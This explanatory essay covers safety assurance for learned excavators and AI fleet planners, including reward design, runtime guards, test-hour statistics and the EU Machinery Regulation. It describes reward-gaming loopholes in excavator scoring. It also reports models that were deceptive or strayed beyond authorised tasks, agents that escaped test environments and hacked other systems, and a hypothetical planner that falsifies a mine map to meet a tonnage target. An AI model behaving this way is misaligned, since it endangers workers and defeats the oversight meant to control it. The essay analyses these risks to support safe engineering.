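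A fence is also easier to trust, because an inspector can drive the digger up to it and see whether it stops, and the result doesn't depend on the reward for the job. With a penalty, the digger's choice depends on that reward, as well as on λ, the auxiliary goals and the accuracy of the learned values. Suppose the farm offers a bonus for finishing early that raises the reward for the short route from 10 points to 15. If the penalty stays the same, with λ at 1, the short route now scores 8 and the long route 7.25, so the digger takes the short route and crushes the drain.

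The SafeLife evidence also differs from an interlock's safety integrity level, which limits how often the interlock may fail dangerously. The best SafeLife result was a 72% reduction in average damage on familiar levels, which does not measure how often a digger would crush a drain.

A penalty could protect things that nobody thought to fence, but this advantage is smaller than it sounds because the software still needs data showing that the drain exists and what it does. That data has to come from a map, a simulator that includes drains, or the experience of crushing a few. People would no longer have to forbid each kind of damage, but they would still have to find out what is in the ground. The penalty also cannot replace an assessment, in which people can ask the farmer whether the drain still matters or decide against the trench altogether.

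But an assessment happens once, and a digger makes thousands of small choices afterwards. A penalty might be useful for those choices if fences, interlocks and fleet-wide limits had already ruled out the known harms. It would then affect only which of the permitted routes the digger took. A badly chosen λ might slow the work or churn up more soil than necessary, but the digger would still stay off every drain on the map.

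## Learned excavators and general-purpose AI planners

Since mid-August 2026, excavators with learned controllers from Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company, have done paid work on American construction sites without a human operator (Dina, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*, 2026). These machines have more opportunity to pursue a wrong goal than trucks on fixed routes do, and a general-purpose AI model that planned the work of a whole fleet might have even more.

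### Rushby's continuum

The confidence engineers can justify in such a machine depends on how much of its work the AI does. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, specialists in dependable computing, describe a continuum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything".

Machines such as self-driving cars are near one end of the range of AI systems, with a lot of conventional engineering around their learned parts. Systems built for one purpose, such as logistics, come next and use AI developed for that purpose. Engineers who know the purpose can list the ways the system could do harm and work out how dependable it has to be. In systems further along, AI provides most of the functions and the rest is little more than a wrapper. At the far end, a general-purpose language model takes written instructions and acts on a computer,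 doing almost any job an office worker might do. People then find it hard to define a correct result in advance or to check for one.

| Machine | What the AI does | What rules or people do |
|---|---|---|
| Haul truck on a predefined route | Little or nothing | Choose the route, speed and stopping point |
| Camera-guided weeder | Tells weeds from crops | Turn each identification into a spray or a cut |
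| Learned excavator | Interprets the ground and moves the bucket | Decide what to dig and where |
| Fleet planner built on a general-purpose model | Interprets the goal and assigns the jobs | Set whatever limits the company adds |

In this field, *assurance* means justifying a claim that a system will rarely or never do certain harmful things. It gets harder along the continuum because engineers understand less of what produces the behaviour. They can read a truck's braking rule and reason about every case it covers, but a learned controller's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that training adjusted, which nobody can read in the same way.

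Testing can't easily make up the difference. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby give the rule of thumb that a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing, if nothing else is known about it. It would therefore take about 115,000 years to show by tests alone that an airliner's controls fail less than once in a billion hours.

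Fleets with more modest targets can more easily gather enough operating hours to show that they meet them. A fleet of 500 trucks, each running 6,000 hours a year, would accumulate a million hours in four months. But those hours are good evidence only within the same operating domain. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the new version wasn't running during those hours.

Testing provides stronger evidence of safety when engineers understand the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers already have strong grounds to believe a system has few or no faults, a trouble-free period can justify confidence in a future one about ten times as long. Makers of a rule-based truck can get this benefit by analysing its software, but makers of a learned excavator mostly can't unless they move the safety-critical decisions out of the learned system.

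### Turning a digging job into a score

Engineers train excavators in two main ways. In *imitation learning*, they adjust the software until its commands closely match those in recordings of an expert at work. In *reinforcement learning*, the software tries different actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

*ExT* (Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025) combined the two. A controller trained by reinforcement learning supplied 150,000 successful simulated digs, equivalent to about 15 days of continuous work. Hand-written software supplied 150,000 examples each of dumping soil and moving the empty bucket. A person took over the simulated machine 2,000 times to show how to back out after hitting a buried obstacle. A single larger model then learned to imitate the controller, the software and the person.

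Software trained by imitation has no task score to exploit, but it can copy an expert's faults. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to imitate a digging controller, and when they changed the soil, the terrain or the bucket, the model did about as badly as the controller. If a flaw in the score used to train the controller had led to a bad habit, the model could have copied that habit without being trained on the score.

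In reinforcement learning, the score is part of the specification. In *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators*, Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues (2025) set out to pick up boulders with an ordinary digging bucket. Their controller makes about six decisions a second, and they scored its work as follows.

| What earns points | Points |
|---|---|
| Bucket in line with the boulder | Up to 0.005 per decision |
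| Bucket close to the boulder | 0.01 per decision |
| Bucket beneath the boulder | 0.01 per decision |
| Boulder inside the bucket | 0.075 per decision |
| Bucket curled to hold the boulder | 0.05 per decision |
| Boulder near the target height | Up to 0.05 per decision |
| Finishing the job | 20, once |

The controller also loses points for jerky commands, moving the bucket too fast, turning the cab while digging, and failing.

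The small rewards are there because an untrained controller would almost never finish by luck and so would learn nothing from the 20 points alone. But they can also make delaying score higher than finishing promptly. A controller that has the boulder secure in the bucket, just below the target height, earns about 0.2 points per decision by staying there, whereas finishing earns 20 points and ends the run. Training software normally discounts later rewards, but finishing promptly scores higher only if the discount is more than about 1% per decision. With a smaller discount, the highest-scoring plan is to hold the boulder there until the 29-second time limit is nearly up, then finish. Grütter and colleagues don't report any such delays, but their success rates wouldn't reveal them, because a controller that delayed and then finished would still count as successful.

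*Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (Molaei, Heravi and Ghabcheloo, 2025) uses a score without this flaw. The simulated excavator earns 5 points at every step while the rock is within 20 cm of a target position and the cab is nearly level. Each run lasts a fixed time, so the excavator scores more by getting the rock there early. It loses smaller amounts for distance from the target, energy use, jerky movement and tilting. But the score depends on where the rock is, with no separate check that it is inside the bucket, so the excavator could score as much with a rock balanced on the bucket's teeth as with one resting safely inside.

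Everyday jobs have similar gaps. The obvious score for "fill the bucket" is the volume of soil in it, which by itself gives a controller no reason to avoid digging too deep. Zhai and colleagues' digging task therefore includes a maximum depth and a line at which the bucket must pull up. For "reach the grade", which means shaping the ground to a planned surface, the obvious score is how closely a laser scan matches the plan. But loose soil smoothed over a hole could match the plan as well as firm ground does, then sink when a truck drives over it.

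Designers know about such gaps and add penalties to close them. *Autonomous loading of ore piles with Load-Haul-Dump machines using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a loader that could score well in simulation while burying the underside of its bucket in the ore pile. On a real machine, that could lift the front axle and cause damage, so the researchers added a penalty to compensate for "simulation deficiencies". In *Learning Tool-Aware Adaptive Compliant Control for Autonomous Regolith Excavation* (2025), a machine that digs loose, moon-like soil earns points for each simulated particle it lifts and loses points for stirring up dust. Simulating the particles takes so much computing that the software recalculates these points only every two seconds, which makes it harder to learn which movement earned them.

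The excavator researchers add each penalty by hand to cover a harm that somebody thought of. The general side-effect penalties in SafeLife were meant to reduce this work. Adding terms by hand does seem to help. In *Automatic Evaluation of Excavator Operators using Learned Reward Functions* (2022), simulated excavators trained on the task score alone behaved least like human experts. Adding a reward for moving as experts do also improved their task performance.

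### What learned excavators can do

Grütter and colleagues tested their controller on a real 12-ton excavator, in 40 trials with small and large boulders in soft and hard soil. It succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 83% for a human operator with about 300 hours of experience. The gap was widest for small boulders in hard soil, where the controller succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the operator in 8, though ten trials are too few to measure the difference well.

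Most of the failures came from poor perception. The sensors sat on the cab, so the arm and bucket could hide a small boulder just as the machine reached for it. The software then lost the boulder's position, which the operator remembered. In soft soil, the bucket sometimes filled with earth until the boulder fell out. These are ordinary failures, since any operator could tell what task the machine was attempting.

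The controller also developed a technique that nobody had programmed. In soft ground it dug straight in, but in hard ground it dragged the bucket along the surface, on a path about 40% longer. People do much the same. The technique was useful, but an engineer would have had trouble predicting it from the table of points, and would have had the same trouble predicting a harmful one.

In simulation, a controller that had learned to fill a bucket with soil picked up 86% of small boulders in soft soil, where they came up with the earth, but none of the large ones in hard soil. The specialised controller averaged 94% across the simulated conditions, and its success rate was about a quarter lower in the field. Molaei and colleagues' results, all from simulation, suggest a similar sensitivity to changed conditions. Their controller succeeded 9 times in 10 under training conditions, 8 in 10 with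 new rocks and 7 in 10 with new soil.

Digging is further advanced than lifting boulders. Zhai and colleagues' model ran six cycles of digging, dumping and returning on a real excavator, averaging 0.96 cubic metres and 36 seconds a cycle. A few hand-written rules determined when it switched from one job to the next. The model could also detect a buried rock from the way the arm stalled, and back out. In *From Target Selection to Digging* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a scaled-down hydraulic excavator chose each digging spot from a laser map of the pile and averaged 6.52 kg a scoop, compared with 2.68 kg for a fixed digging motion.

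Retraining can also weaken skills it was not meant to change. When Zhai and colleagues adapted their model to new digging conditions in simulation, it became much less accurate at moving the arm. A penalty for moving too far from the original model largely prevented this. A company that adapts its excavators to clay still has to retest everything else they do.

Commercial machines are now ahead of the published trials in at least one respect, because they work among construction crews. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) names Sundt Construction and Zachry Construction as customers. *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (Move the Needle, 2026) reports that Sundt uses the machines on a water treatment project in Nevada and that another contractor uses them for earthworks in Texas. Bedrock adds sensors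 and a computer to an existing excavator, which it says takes less than a day. A site manager sets the plan, and the learned system interprets the surroundings, plans the movements and digs. An autonomous excavator from Develon first worked on a live construction site in 2026, according to MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction*.

No incident figures for these excavators seem to be public yet, and less than four months of unattended work at a few sites would be too little to estimate an incident rate. Bedrock Robotics' *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World* mentions "tens of thousands of hours in the field", much of it presumably with an operator in the cab. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure would give only a 50% chance of another 30,000 without one. Safety integrity level 2 demands far greater reliability,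 but Bedrock could reach it without a million hours of digging if a simpler system, which engineers can analyse, provides the protection.

### Who plans the fleet

Bedrock wants to move well beyond single excavators to "fleets that can self-orchestrate across machine types", according to Building Design+Construction's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites* (2026). Bedrock says on its website that machines of all types will coordinate "tomorrow". Coordinating such fleets doesn't require a general-purpose model. Mines already use dispatch software to assign trucks to shovels, and Zhai and colleagues needed only a few rules to sequence one excavator's jobs.

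As of December 2026, no mine, quarry or construction site appears to have publicly documented using a general-purpose model to dispatch a fleet. Research proposals also give the model a smaller role. In *Future Mining*, Rahman, Jewel and Madria (2026) propose that a language model combine readings from cameras, laser scanners and gas sensors into a written description of conditions in a mine. Control-room staff would read it and decide what to do. A wrong description could mislead them, but the model would not directly control any trucks.

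A company might go further so that a manager could type "finish the north cut before the rain and keep the crusher fed" and have a general-purpose model turn this into jobs for forty machines. With conventional dispatch software, somebody must first express the goal as numbers. The model can also work from a weather report, a maintenance note or a complaint from a neighbour.

The 2026 evidence about such models is a reason for caution. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. In December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission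 was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

These cases are the most direct evidence so far that a fleet could end up pursuing the wrong goal, although none involved a truck or an excavator, and OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release. Unlike a haul truck, a general-purpose planner could act beyond its task if somebody gave it the means.

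Suppose a planner has to move 60,000 tonnes by the end of a shift, and a closed ramp makes the haul too long to meet that target. If the planner can edit the mine's map, it could mark the ramp as open. Every truck would then follow its map correctly and drive onto unstable ground. The mine can prevent this by letting the planner propose jobs but not change the map, the speed limits or its own permissions. If Branwen is right that tools tend to become agents, companies will feel pressure to grant that access anyway, because a planner that can correct the map saves staff from having to do it.

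### A layer that only enforces limits

Bloomfield and Rushby propose treating the learned parts as untrusted and adding a *guard*, a separate and much simpler system that checks each action while the machine is running and overrides any that would break a limit. Engineers verify the guard thoroughly and need to assume very little about the AI it checks.

On an excavator, the learned controller might ask for the bucket to swing left at a certain speed. The guard compares the bucket's position and speed with the closed zones on its map and calculates how far the bucket would travel before it could stop:

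stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A bucket moving at 0.6 metres a second needs 1.02 metres to stop, given a delay of 1.2 seconds (the longest that Grütter and colleagues simulated) and an assumed deceleration of 0.6 metres per second squared. It travels 0.72 metres during the delay and 0.30 metres while braking. If a buried gas main's exclusion zone begins a metre away, the guard must already be slowing the bucket. The calculation is the same whether the request came from a person, a learned controller or a planner with a strange plan. Similar checks can cap the machine's travel speed or the force of its arm.

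*IL-ACT* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this for a simulated 30-ton excavator. A policy learned from human operators proposes the joint movements, a conventional controller corrects them, and a final stage restricts them according to stopping distance. The excavator reached all 100 assigned positions in sequence, which suggests that such a limit need not prevent the machine from doing its work. Nobody has yet shown how well the system works on a real excavator in mud.

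A guard can keep a machine out of a closed zone only if the zone is on the map, the machine's position reading is correct and the brakes work. A solar storm like the one in May 2024 could make the position reading wrong, and haul trucks have slid on wet ramps even with working brakes. Stopping can also be dangerous. Molaei and colleagues warn that halting an arm abruptly could throw a rock out of the bucket, possibly towards the cab, so the guard has to slow the arm gently, which means starting earlier.

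Protecting people is harder than protecting a gas main, because people move and aren't on the map. A guard that has to recognise a person may itself need machine learning, and then it is open to the same doubts as the controller. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have made the same errors.

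A second detector of a different design would help, but thick dust could blind both at once, so the beta-factor matters here too. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that there is no practical way to prove that two detectors fail independently.

It is often better to change the job so that the guard can stay simple. A quarry operator can fence off the digging area and stop every machine when the gate opens. This is harder on a construction site, where the appeal of Bedrock's excavators is that they work alongside existing crews.

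Guards also need testing on real hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm and built monitors to check them during operation. The monitors caught faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose, but physical trials exposed problems with requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems in general still unresolved.

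Even a perfect guard does not help an excavator or planner choose sensibly among permitted actions. An excavator can undercut a slope without leaving its zone or exceeding its force limit. A planner can send all the waste rock to the nearest approved dump, even if that dump drains into a creek. More selenium would then reach the river, even though every truck obeyed every limit. A mine could cap the tonnage at that dump and have the guard enforce the cap, but someone would first have to know that the dump drains into the creek.

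Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that aligning opaque AI systems is an "intractable problem" and that engineers should concentrate on using such systems safely. This is convincing for an excavator, because its purpose is specific and most of its serious hazards can be defined by a speed, a place or a force. It is less convincing for a general-purpose planner. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves acknowledge that it is hard to say what a correct result is for such systems, and a guard can't enforce a limit that nobody can state. Better-behaved planners would therefore be valuable, even if nobody could prove how well they behave.

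Until then, the guard's records would be useful. If a planner's proposals hit the limits twice a week in March and thirty times a week in June, something has changed, even if no machine has entered a closed zone. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend collecting such *safety performance indicators* across a population of machines, and a fleet would gather them quickly.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation will give manufacturers a reason to keep the guard separate. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers machinery placed on the market from 20 January 2027.

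Under the regulation, manufacturers can assess most machinery for compliance themselves. But an independent body must assess any machine-learning system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function. A safety function protects against a risk, for example by stopping an excavator when a person comes too close. The requirement applies whether the manufacturer buys the system as a component or builds it into the machine.

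The rule requires outside assessment of self-evolving systems that perform a safety function. A learned controller that only fills the bucket performs no such function if a conventional guard keeps people safe, so it doesn't need the assessment. A learned person detector that triggers the brakes may well need it. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a detector that was trained in the factory and never changes afterwards, since its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves.

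Under the regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine in a way its maker didn't foresee, and so creates a new hazard or increases a risk, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A company that converts an ordinary excavator into a driverless one would probably take on those obligations too.

The regulation also sets requirements for control systems that have self-evolving behaviour and work with some degree of autonomy. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must allow its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the records must be kept for a year. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".

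A guard can enforce the movement space with a map and a stopping distance. An inspector can easily check whether an excavator that can only dig has kept to its defined task. But a manufacturer that put a general-purpose model in charge would have to define the task precisely enough for the inspector to tell when the machine had gone beyond it.
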